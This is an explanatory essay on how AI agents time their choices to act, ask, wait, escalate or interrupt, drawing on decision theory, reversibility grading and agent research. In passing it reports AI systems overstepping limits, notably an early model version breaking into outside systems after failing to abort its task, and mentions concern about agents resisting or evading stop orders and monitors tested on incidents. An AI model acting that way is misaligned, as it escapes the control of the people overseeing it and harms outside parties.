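# When AI agents should act, ask, wait, escalate or interrupt

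## The choices an agent makes about time

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. In a tool call, the model asks other software to perform an operation, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending an email, and receives the result as text. The sequence of actions an agent takes on one task is its trajectory. An agent can choose a sensible action but take it at the wrong moment. At each point in the trajectory, it can act, ask, wait, escalate or interrupt, and its timing policy is the explicit or learned rule it uses to choose among these.

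*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent generating a company's quarterly report spends thirty actions building a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at step two could have saved all that work. If the company's fiscal year starts in October, its first quarter runs from October to December, but the agent would have used January to March, so every sum and chart in the table would cover the wrong months.

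The task was underspecified: its instructions lacked something the agent needed to do it correctly. What is missing may be the goal, the data to use, a rule the work must follow, or background knowledge that the user takes for granted. Some gaps are harmless. If the fiscal year started in January, for example, both readings would produce the same report. The missing question was not hard to phrase. Gulati and colleagues tested when and how often models ask questions, and one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, asked a simulated user, "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?"

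The late discovery means the agent loses the work that depended on the wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues define commitment as the fraction of actions so far that causally depend on the missing information. If the agent spent six of its thirty actions finding a template and reading the style guide, and the other twenty-four on calendar-quarter figures, its commitment is 24/30, or 0.8. This fraction doesn't measure the total amount of work lost, though. An agent with one dependent action out of two and an agent with fifteen out of thirty both have a commitment of 0.5, but the second has fourteen more actions to redo.

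### Five options

An agent acts when it takes the next step of the work. It asks when it puts a question to the user, either for clarification (information that is missing or ambiguous) or for confirmation (approval of a specific action before the agent takes it). It waits when it pauses for a reply or defers a message or action, which means holding it back for a better moment. It escalates when it passes a decision, a problem or the whole case to a person with more authority or knowledge. It interrupts when it breaks into whatever a person is doing with a message that calls for immediate attention. These options can overlap. A question is also an interruption if the agent sends it as an alert to the user's phone instead of leaving it in a chat window until the user looks.

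On the quarterly report, any of these can be the right action at the wrong time. The task requires querying the revenue ledger, but if the agent does so two days before the accountants post the quarter's last entries, even a correct query returns incomplete figures. The task also includes emailing the report to the board, but sending it is premature while the agent is still guessing which quarter the board expects.

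The agent can ask its question about fiscal quarters too late or too early. At step thirty-one, the damage has been done. At step one, the agent may not yet have opened last quarter's report, whose cover page could answer the question. Gulati and colleagues describe both errors: an early question may concern something the agent could have inferred from material it has not yet seen, and a late one may follow actions that the agent cannot undo. Step two is therefore a good time to ask only if the agent used step one to look through the available material. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, asks for a similar balance. It tells the model to seek clarification where the ambiguity is genuine, and it lists needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make the model annoying and less useful.

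After an agent asks the user a question, it makes sense to wait only on the steps that depend on the answer. An agent preparing a report for a board meeting can lay out the charts and check the exchange rates in the meantime. If the meeting is at noon and the user hasn't replied by 11:30, a report that states the agent's assumption on the first page is probably more useful than no report.

An agent can also escalate too early or too late. Suppose the user answers, and the agent then finds that the sales and accounting systems show different revenue figures for the quarter. The user may not have the authority to choose between them, in which case the decision belongs to the company's financial controller. If the agent escalates before checking whether the two systems convert currencies on different dates, it may ask the controller to resolve a discrepancy that two more queries would have explained.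 If it escalates after the board has the report, the controller can only issue a correction.

A few minutes can determine whether an interruption helps or harms. Suppose an agent discovers at 11:40 that a report due at noon covers the wrong months. The user needs to know, but is showing slides to a client, and an alert would appear on the projector. An alert at 11:45, when the presentation ends, would do no harm and still leave 15 minutes before the deadline, while one at 12:05 would come too late to help.

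### Three clocks

The timing was wrong for a different reason in each of those cases. The thirty-first step was too late because of the work already done, 12:05 was too late because of a meeting, and 11:40 was a bad time because of what the user was doing. Good timing therefore depends on the position in the trajectory, the elapsed real time, and the state of the other person.

Position in the trajectory is a count of steps. Gulati and colleagues count each tool call and each message from the agent as one action, and they give an event's position as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needs when its instructions are complete. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, instead uses a single landmark, the agent's first substantive deliverable. It sorts runs by whether the agent requests input before that point, after it, or both. Step counts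 suit the study of wasted work because the agent commits itself further by acting. But the count doesn't change while the agent waits, so it can't distinguish a one-second pause from a one-hour pause.

Elapsed real time covers events that happen regardless of the agent's steps, such as deadlines, the closing of the books and edits by colleagues. Thirty steps may take three minutes, or an afternoon if one of them is a large export from a slow database.

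The other person's state is the hardest of these for an agent to observe. The user may be concentrating, talking to someone or asleep. *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) proposes a "Temporal Appropriateness Principle" for agent design. Under this principle, an agent should distinguish moments that invite support from moments that call for restraint, because even help that suits the user and the situation can disrupt at the wrong moment. The person may also have other agents to deal with. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that each lack a fact and can search for it, carry on with work that does not need it, or ask. When two of them pause to ask, both questions wait for the same person. A good moment for one agent's question then depends partly on what the other agent has asked, which the first agent cannot see in its own trajectory.

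An agent's progress through a task and the time of day can favor asking at different moments. Two minutes into the quarterly report, at step two, the agent has almost no work to lose, which favors asking right away. But the user has just begun a call that lasts until eleven, and the report is due at noon. If the agent waits until eleven to ask, the user will be free and an hour will remain to finish the report, provided that the agent avoids steps that depend on the quarter in the meantime. An evaluation that recorded only step numbers would rate a question at step two as well timed even if the user was asleep.

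### Two meanings of interruptibility

Researchers use "interruptibility" of both people and agents, and the two uses come from different traditions. A person's interruptibility is how little harm it does to interrupt them at a given moment. This use comes from human factors psychology and human–computer interaction, which study how alerts and messages interrupt people such as pilots, nurses and office workers.

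An agent's interruptibility is how easily and safely people can stop or correct it while it works. AI safety researchers study this because they worry that a system might resist or evade an instruction to stop. Anthropic says that if a person with the proper authority wants to stop an action or pause a model altogether, the model may voice disagreement but should not use illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage, to prevent it. The company reasons that stopping is rarely harmful and that the ability to order a stop is an important safety mechanism.

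In the quarterly-report case, the user's interruptibility is low during the call and high at eleven. A person's interruptibility changes from minute to minute, and the agent has to estimate it. The agent's own interruptibility matters if the user glances at the draft at step eighteen, sees the wrong months and presses stop. The agent should then halt at once and leave the shared spreadsheet in a usable state, so a fast halt that leaves half a table behind meets only part of the definition. Developers have to build this ability in before the agent starts work.

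### Reversible and irreversible actions

A badly timed step matters more when it can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can adapt in the middle of a run, divides the agent's situation at time *t* into a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E*ₜ is the agent's internal state, held in its context, which is the text it has accumulated so far. *W*ₜ is the set of changes its actions have made to the outside world. An agent can always roll back its context by cutting off the later text, but it can only partly roll back its changes to the world.

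The theory then sorts actions by their effect on *W*. Some, such as a database query, change nothing. An action *a* is reversible if another action *a*⁻¹ cancels it, so that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing. The paper writes this as exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. An action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or if compensating for it would take too many resources. Thirty steps of calculation on the wrong quarter waste computing time and perhaps a morning. Emailing the wrong figures to the board is worse, because a second email can't undo the board's reading of the first.

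Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tie reversibility to circumstances as well as to the action, whereas the formula makes it look like a fixed property of the action. By their account, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may provide the record without meeting the other two requirements. Deleting a message after outsiders have read it fails the last requirement, since they still know what it said.

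Actions also differ in how fully they can be undone, and Waghmare and Sufi grade tool calls from R0 to R4, the worst class. Calls that only read are R0. An R1 call must be possible to undo exactly, while an R2 call may leave a limited difference that the person in charge accepts. Destructive operations inside a closed system are R3 by default. R4 covers deliberate disclosure to outsiders and any call that the classifier does not recognise. In their draft registry of 536 tools, 333 are R0, and more than half of the other 203 are R4 (115 tools). These ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the grades matched the registry for only 75 of 148 tools.

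An action can also stop being safely reversible as time passes. Suppose the agent overwrites the revenue sheet in a shared file at 10:00 and keeps a copy of the old version. At 10:05 it can restore the old version and nobody loses anything. At 10:30 a colleague adds a column of forecasts. Restoring the copy now would return the file to its original state but delete the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi consider two safer procedures. The agent can restore the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, or it can merge the versions and hold off where the edits overlap.

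This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Revisable by Design* that each task has a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which is determined by the tools and known before the work begins. The tools do limit what an agent could ever undo, but what it can still undo at half past ten also depends on who has read or edited the file since ten.

### Hours of work instead of one reply

A chatbot that answers a single message faces few of these choices. Its user has just written and is presumably still there. Little changes while the chatbot replies, and a bad reply usually wastes a minute of the user's time. The chatbot can answer or ask what the user meant.

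Agents now run for much longer than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported in February 2026 that the longest sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had grown in three months from under 25 minutes of work before stopping to over 45. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both point to work that continues after the user has left the screen.

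Once the user has left, both stopping and carrying on become risky. An agent might be unsure, three minutes into a task, which months a fiscal quarter covers. If it asks and then stops, a user who is out for the afternoon will return to only three minutes of work. If it carries on without asking, the whole afternoon's work may cover the wrong months. Other people are also using the same files in the meantime, and an instruction that was correct at nine may be out of date by two.

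Anthropic asks its model to raise concerns before a task begins where it can, because an incomplete action sometimes does more harm than finishing or never starting. It compares the model to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop in the middle. This advice concerns the agent's own decision to abandon a task and does not justify resisting a person who orders a stop. It works best when the reasons for concern are visible at the start. An agent relabelling a company's archive from calendar to fiscal quarters may find only at the fortieth file that another department relies on the old labels, when the archive is already split between the two systems.

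## Weighing action, a question and inaction

An agent usually has to decide what to do without knowing exactly what its user wants. Acting may produce something the user doesn't want, doing nothing may leave the user to do the work by hand, and asking takes up the user's time. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz showed how to compare these risks using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. His analysis was about office software that offers help unprompted, but it also applies to agents.

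Horvitz starts with the probability *p* that the user has a particular goal, given the evidence the program can observe. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number measuring how good it is for the user.

Suppose a user opens an email that reads, "Can we go over the Q1 figures on Thursday?" The agent could add a meeting to the user's calendar, ask first, or do nothing. The table gives illustrative utilities for each option.

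| | User wants the meeting added | User doesn't want it added |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adds it | 1 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Agent asks first | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Leaving the third row aside for now, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- Doing nothing: 0.4 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

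Plotted against *p*, these are two straight lines, one rising and one falling, that cross at *p* = 0.6. The agent should add the meeting if *p* is above that threshold and leave the calendar alone if it is below.

The threshold depends only on *L*, the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it (0.9 − 0 = 0.9), and *B*, the benefit of acting when the user does (1 − 0.4 = 0.6). It equals *L*/(*L* + *B*), or 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Horvitz points out that both vary with the situation. A user who is concentrating on something else loses more from an unwanted action, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the agent fails to help. If the value of not acting when the user wants action falls from 0.4 to 0.1, *B* rises to 0.9 and the threshold drops to 0.5.

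### Asking as a third option

Asking adds a third line to the graph, 0.85*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.15*p*. Horvitz expects this line to be flatter than the one for acting. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but a user who wants the action would rather the agent took it without asking.

The line for asking crosses the line for inaction at *p* = 0.31 and the line for acting at *p* = 0.82. These two thresholds replace the single one, so the agent should do nothing below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.82, and act above 0.82. At *p* = 0.6, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.6, while asking is worth 0.79.

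Now suppose the user is busy, which lowers both values of asking by 0.2. The line for asking becomes 0.5 + 0.15*p*. At *p* = 0.6 it reaches only 0.59, so asking is never the best choice, and the agent again has a single threshold at 0.6. An agent that is 70 percent sure would add the meeting without asking, although it would have asked if the user had been free.

That seems like the wrong lesson to draw from a user being busy, and it results from changing only the third row. By Horvitz's reasoning, an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating. If its value falls from 0 to −0.3, asking becomes the best choice again, but only between about 0.62 and 0.70. The agent might also do better to wait a limited time for the user to be free before asking, which researchers call bounded deferral.

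### LookOut

Horvitz built this analysis into LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut compared the estimate with its two thresholds to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open an appointment form with its best guesses filled in. The user could edit the form before saving it.

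Several features made a wrong guess less disruptive. If LookOut couldn't work out a specific day and time, it opened the calendar at the likely week. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and if the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for a reply when the estimated probability was higher, or when it detected the user saying something like "hmm".

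LookOut also had to time its offer well, because an offer that appears as soon as a message opens may distract someone who is still reading it. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before they started the scheduling tool themselves, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message along a roughly S-shaped curve. In one user's data, the delays all fell within ten seconds. LookOut came with a default delay based on these studies, but it could also learn a delay from an individual user's habits.

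LookOut used the probability to determine whether to offer help and the reading-time model to determine when. Horvitz notes that a designer could combine the two by making the utilities change over time. He reports no trial comparing LookOut with a version that lacked the thresholds or the delay, so the paper doesn't show how much either feature helped.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns something before deciding. Ronald Howard gave the idea its standard form in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. His example was a construction company bidding for a contract. He calculated the most the company should pay to learn the lowest competing bid, which is its expected profit from bidding with that knowledge minus its expected profit without it.

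In the calendar example, the agent's best choice without asking at *p* = 0.5 is to do nothing, which is worth 0.65. If it knew for certain what the user wants, it would add the meeting in half of cases (worth 1) and leave the calendar alone in the other half (worth 0.9), for an average of 0.95. Subtracting as before gives 0.30, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the most that any answer to this question could be worth.

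The payoffs in the table already include the loss from asking. Asking first gives 0.85 where a fully informed agent would get 1, and 0.7 where it would get 0.9, so the loss is 0.15 or 0.20, an average of 0.175 at *p* = 0.5. That is less than 0.30, so the agent should ask. When the user is busy, the average loss rises to 0.375, so the agent should not ask.

Real answers are often imperfect. Suppose the user replies without rereading the email and gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time. A "yes" raises *p* to 0.8, making it best to act, and a "no" lowers it to 0.2, making it best to do nothing. Each choice has an expected value of 0.8. The answer improves the expected outcome by only 0.15, less than the 0.175 lost by asking, so the question is no longer worthwhile.

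An answer that can't change the agent's decision is worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. For example, the fiscal-quarter question has no value at a company whose fiscal year starts in January. So uncertainty alone is a poor guide to whether to ask.

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018), which predates language-model agents, used the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to rank clarification questions about written posts. For each question, a neural network estimated how likely each answer was and how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula has no term for the downsides of asking, so it can pick the best question from a list but can't determine whether an agent should ask at all.

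### Waiting before an irreversible step

Waiting can also be valuable if new information will arrive in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher studied this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land that a developer could build on now or later. Building on the land can't be undone, and the benefits of preserving it may become clearer with time.

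An agent clearing space on a company server faces a similar choice. It could delete an old folder today or wait until tomorrow, when a colleague will announce whether another department still needs it. The agent estimates a 20 percent chance that another department does. Deleting the folder today saves 2 units of storage cost immediately. From tomorrow on, having deleted it is worth 10 if no other department needs it and −30 if one does. Keeping the folder is worth 0.

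Deleting today has an expected value of 2 + (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, or 4 more, because the agent can hear the coming announcement first and then delete the folder only if nobody needs it. An agent that ignores the announcement would value waiting at only 2, the expected value of deleting the folder tomorrow regardless, and so would prefer to delete today.

The option value of delay is the difference between the two estimates of waiting, here 8 − 2 = 6. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in general form as

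E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]).

In the first term the agent chooses after learning the facts, and in the second it chooses before. The difference is never negative, and Fisher notes that it doesn't depend on risk aversion. But it can be smaller than the loss from waiting. For example, if deleting the folder today saved 7 units instead of 2, the agent should delete it today.

This argument depends on the deletion being irreversible. If the agent could restore the folder from a backup without loss or effort, it could delete it today and bring it back tomorrow if necessary, which would be worth 2 + 8 = 10. The argument also assumes that the news will arrive whatever the agent does, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call "independent learning". An agent often can't count on that. If the colleague doesn't know that anyone is thinking of deleting the folder,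 the agent learns nothing by waiting a day unless it also asks.

### Language-model agents that estimate the value of a question

Horvitz's program had one question and one possible goal, but a language-model agent may have dozens of possible questions and has to estimate the value of each. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) uses the model itself to do this. The model lists the user's possible intentions with a probability for each, and the method identifies the best action given those probabilities. For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers and how each would change the probabilities. A question's net value is the expected improvement in the best action, minus a fixed penalty *c* for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a net value above zero.

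Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient from 15 possible diseases, recommending a flight, and shopping from an incomplete request. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, tuning both alternatives to each task. Their method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

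The stakes matter when an agent decides whether to ask another question. With a confidence threshold of 90 percent, the agent stopped after asking a patient nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. With the value-of-information method, the estimated value of another question at that point was still well above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the agent continued to a thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, the agent using this method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with 55 percent confidence, while the confidence rule required seventeen questions for the same guess.

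Dong and colleagues' method lost its advantage when the penalty for each question was high. They varied the penalty for Gemini on the combined animal and diagnosis task. The method's largest lead, 1.36 points, came at a penalty of 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best alternative, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the model was probably overestimating what its questions would achieve. A simple rule also did as well as the method in some conditions with a low penalty. At 0.01, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the method and 14.40 with the largest fixed number of questions.

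*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) focuses more narrowly on uncertainty about a tool call's parameters, such as the recipient of a message or the date of a booking. The tool's documentation often lists the permitted values for each parameter. The paper's system, SAGE-Agent, treats every permitted value of a missing parameter as equally likely. Suppose a flight booking lacks a cabin class (three options) and a seat type (two options). Any complete guess has a 1/6 chance of being right. Learning the cabin class raises that chance to 1/2, a gain of 1/3, while learning the seat type raises it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, so SAGE-Agent would ask about the cabin first.

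This avoids some needless questions. If a user wants to call "Alex from work" and only one of two contacts named Alex has a work number, the agent can tell from the contact list which one to call. But the calculation counts only the probability of getting the tool call exactly right, so a wrong seat type matters as much as a wrong destination. It also penalizes only repeated questions about the same parameter, not the first one.

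Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, their own set of 716 tasks with a simulated user. Running on GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent made 59.7 percent of tool calls correctly on ambiguous requests, compared with 55.7 percent for the best alternative. The "7–39%" improvement in their abstract is relative to the alternatives' scores. SAGE-Agent also asked fewer questions, 1.39 per task compared with 2.56. The drop in questions seems more impressive than the four-point gain in accuracy. SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete.

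They also used the same uncertainty estimates to train small models, giving larger rewards for confident, correct tool calls and for questions asked when uncertainty was high. On When2Call, which tests how well a model chooses between calling a tool, asking, declining and answering directly, this training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 36.5 to 65.2 percent with direct prompting. Ordinary rewards raised it to 55.0 percent. When the researchers instead scored the probabilities that the model assigned to each option, the score rose only from 34.5 to 35.9 percent, so the gain depends heavily on how the model is tested.

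### Where the utilities come from

All of these methods need someone to put numbers on the outcomes. *UtilityBench* (2026) likewise notes that someone must specify how bad each outcome is before a model's confidence can be used to make decisions. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, which is easier, but Horvitz notes that any such threshold implies a set of utilities. Someone who wants an agent to act only above 90 percent confidence is in effect treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a missed one.

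The penalty for asking a question is especially hard to set. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification. The tenth question is therefore penalized no more than the first, and a question during a client presentation no more than one during a coffee break. The size of the penalty changed which of the simpler rules they tried with Gemini worked best. At a penalty of 0.01, the best rule was to ask until the model was 90 percent confident, and at 0.20 it was not to ask at all.

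Some considerations, such as permission, may not belong in the utility comparison. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats authorization as a constraint. The agent first rules out any external action that it doesn't know it may take, then compares the utilities of the remaining options, which can include asking for permission. If lack of permission were only a factor to weigh, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and an agent could email the board without approval because the report seemed valuable enough.

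### Whether the probabilities are right

A model's probabilities are calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. An agent that compares a poorly calibrated probability with a threshold can choose the wrong action. If the agent in the calendar example estimates *p* at 0.85 when it is really 0.5, it will add the meeting, which has an expected utility of 0.5, instead of asking, which has an expected utility of 0.775.

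Agents can greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate those chances before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues found that calibration was reasonable in an animal game but worse in medical diagnosis, where the stakes were higher.

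Training can make an agent somewhat better at predicting its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but it didn't learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Results on a shopping task were inconclusive.

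An agent's estimated chance of success, even if perfectly calibrated, may be the wrong probability for deciding whether to ask. The agent may expect to fail because the request is vague or because the work is hard, and the user can often fix only the vagueness. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent give one number for its confidence in its next action and another for how much the request leaves open, and only the second number triggers a question.

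The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that GPT-4o's decisions to withhold an answer depended mainly on its confidence, and much less on the difficulty of the question. The switch from answering to abstaining was gradual. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *λ* and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. As the penalty rose, the models' average scores on hard questions fell well below zero, even though they could have scored zero by never answering. The two findings are compatible, because a model can abstain more often when it is unsure and still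 fail to become more cautious when the penalty rises.

### The option of asking later

Horvitz's thresholds come from comparing the options at a single moment. In a longer task, an agent that doesn't ask now can usually ask later, which changes the value of asking now. In the calendar example at *p* = 0.5, asking is worth 0.775. Suppose the agent can first read an earlier message in the thread, which takes 0.02 off the plan's value and has a 60 percent chance of settling what the user wants. If it doesn't, the agent can still ask. This plan is worth 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.775 − 0.02 = 0.86, so the agent should read first, although it would have asked immediately under the single-moment comparison.

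A question can also become less valuable if the agent delays asking it, because the agent may meanwhile do work that depends on a wrong assumption. Value-of-information theory predicts that timing matters for this reason, but Gulati and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not measured how much.

Sometimes the agent can learn by acting. If it adds the wrong meeting, the user may correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REVOIR, which counts what the agent would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting. The agent then asks a question only if asking is still worth more. In the calendar example, easy corrections would shrink the range in which the agent should ask. If they raised the value of an unwanted meeting from 0 to 0.6, the agent should ask only between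 0.31 and 0.40, and act above that. This doesn't apply to an email to the board, which the user can't take back.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with a simulated user. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the user could correct its answers. On cooking tasks with hidden user preferences, where the agent had to ask all its questions before starting, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The researchers have not yet tested REVOIR with real users.

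REVOIR still looks only one step ahead, which its developers call myopic, and so does the method of Dong and colleagues. This can make an agent ask too few questions. Suppose that two departments might each need the folder on the server, independently and with a probability of 40 percent, and that deleting it is again worth 10 if neither needs it and −30 otherwise. If the first department says it doesn't need the folder, deletion still has an expected value of −6, so the agent would keep the folder whatever the answer. A one-step calculation therefore gives the first question a value of zero, and the agent never asks. Yet asking the first department, and then the second if the first doesn't need the folder, has an expected net value of 2 when each question subtracts 1 from the value.

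## Whether good timing is part of alignment

An agent may ask a question too late because it misjudged how useful the answer would be, which is a lack of skill, or because it gave too little weight to what its user wanted. The second looks like a failure of alignment, the goal of making AI systems act as the people they work for intend. This difference matters to developers because making models more capable may fix the first problem without fixing the second.

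The case for counting timing as part of alignment rests on three premises:

1. An aligned agent serves what its principals want. A principal is a person or organization that the agent works for, such as its user or the company that deployed it.
2. People want things done at suitable moments, and they want a say before an irreversible step.
3. An agent can follow every rule about what to do and still do it at the wrong time.

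If all three hold, an agent with bad timing is to that extent badly aligned. In the quarterly-report example, the agent was right to build a table and to ask about fiscal quarters, but it did the two in the wrong order.

The second premise is too strong. Someone who turns on a setting that applies code changes automatically has chosen not to approve each one, and would find repeated approval requests annoying. People probably want to control which steps need their approval. They also disagree about which moments are suitable, so the same timing can suit one user and not another.

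### Skill and intention

A helpful colleague can still phone at a bad moment because they didn't know about a meeting. If alignment concerns only what an agent is trying to do, bad timing is a mistake in carrying out a good aim, and better models will make fewer such mistakes. This objection is to the first premise, because an agent can try to serve its user and fail.

Many timing errors fit that description. An agent with no access to the user's calendar can't know about the client call, and giving it access would solve the problem. But an agent may also have the information it needs, be able to interpret it, and carry on anyway. In the experiment on verbal confidence described earlier, models kept answering hard questions and losing points when they could have scored zero by abstaining.

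One way to tell the two kinds of error apart is to show the model the same evidence outside the task. If it draws the right conclusion there but not while working, it has the basic ability, and lack of knowledge may not explain the error. The test isn't conclusive, because the model may still lack the skill of keeping track of evidence over hundreds of steps.

### Agents and interfaces

Microsoft's guidelines for human–AI interaction advise designers to choose when a system acts or interrupts based on the user's current task and environment. Much of this needs no judgment from the model, since software can hold back alerts during meetings or require a click before any deletion. Perhaps timing is therefore a matter of interface design that alignment researchers can leave to designers.

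Fixed rules work when a designer can list the relevant steps in advance. Requiring a click before every deletion would protect the user's files, but it wouldn't have helped with the quarterly report, where the damage came from an unstated guess about the calendar. Requiring approval for everything doesn't work either. OpenAI (2025) warned in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve every request automatically.

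So someone or something has to pick out the steps that matter during the work. A second model that monitors the agent can do part of this. Anthropic tested such monitors on records of three serious incidents involving its own models, and found that the ones it uses in Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic holds that Claude should behave appropriately even when the other layers of defense fail.

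The interface still determines which options an agent has, and good judgment about when to stop is of little use if the agent has no way to stop. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### Policies and histories

The third objection, a formal one, is that a full account of what an agent should do in every situation would already cover when to do it. In reinforcement learning, a policy π(*a* | *h*ₜ) gives the probability of each action *a*, including waiting, after a history *h*ₜ of everything the agent has observed and done up to time *t*. Deleting a folder before the user approves and deleting it afterwards are the same action after two different histories, and the policy already assigns a probability to each.

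This is correct, so the third premise can only be true of the rules people actually write, not of a complete set of rules. The rules people write mostly concern single actions, such as "don't share customer data". A rule can specify order ("get approval before deleting"), but nobody can write one for every assumption an agent might make in a thirty-step task.

The formula also assumes that the history contains everything that matters for timing. If an agent's record has no clock times, the policy must treat quick and slow replies the same way, no matter how well the developer trained it.

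In practice, training and tests mostly score the final outcome of a task or a single reply, and both methods can miss bad timing. Suppose one agent asks whether it may delete a folder, hears "yes" and deletes it, while another deletes the folder before asking and also hears "yes". Both end with a deleted folder and a satisfied user, so they get the same score for the outcome. Scoring a single reply also misses the difference, because it leaves out the order of events. An outcome-based test could tell the agents apart by including users who say "no", because the second agent would already have deleted a folder its user wanted to keep.

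A modest version of the argument therefore holds. Timing is part of acting on values such as honesty and avoiding harm, rather than a separate value, and current rules and scores can easily miss it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives advice about timing at several stages of a task. It asks Claude to raise concerns before starting, and to take special care with destructive actions, because a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask its question and keep working productively in the meantime. The constitution leaves Claude to judge which ambiguities are genuine, which actions count as destructive, and how long to wait for a reply.

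In 2025, OpenAI proposed settling more of the questions about timing before the work began. The agent and the user would agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covered which sub-goals the agent could pursue, what side effects were acceptable, and when it had to pause for clarification or approval. Every scope had to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent states its assumptions, a budget of $4,000 and a plan to finish within 24 hours, then asks whether to go ahead before booking anything. The user answers one question at the start instead of separate ones about the flights, the hotel and the transfers.

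This approach suits tasks whose risks are visible at the start. It is less useful when the important question comes up partway through, as with the archive whose old labels turned out to matter to another department. The 2025 edition covered such cases with more general advice. If an instruction seemed to conflict with what the user wanted, or the user might have made a mistake, the model was supposed to lean toward asking before any action that could do damage. It was also supposed to back up data before irreversible steps, so that a late correction would still be possible.

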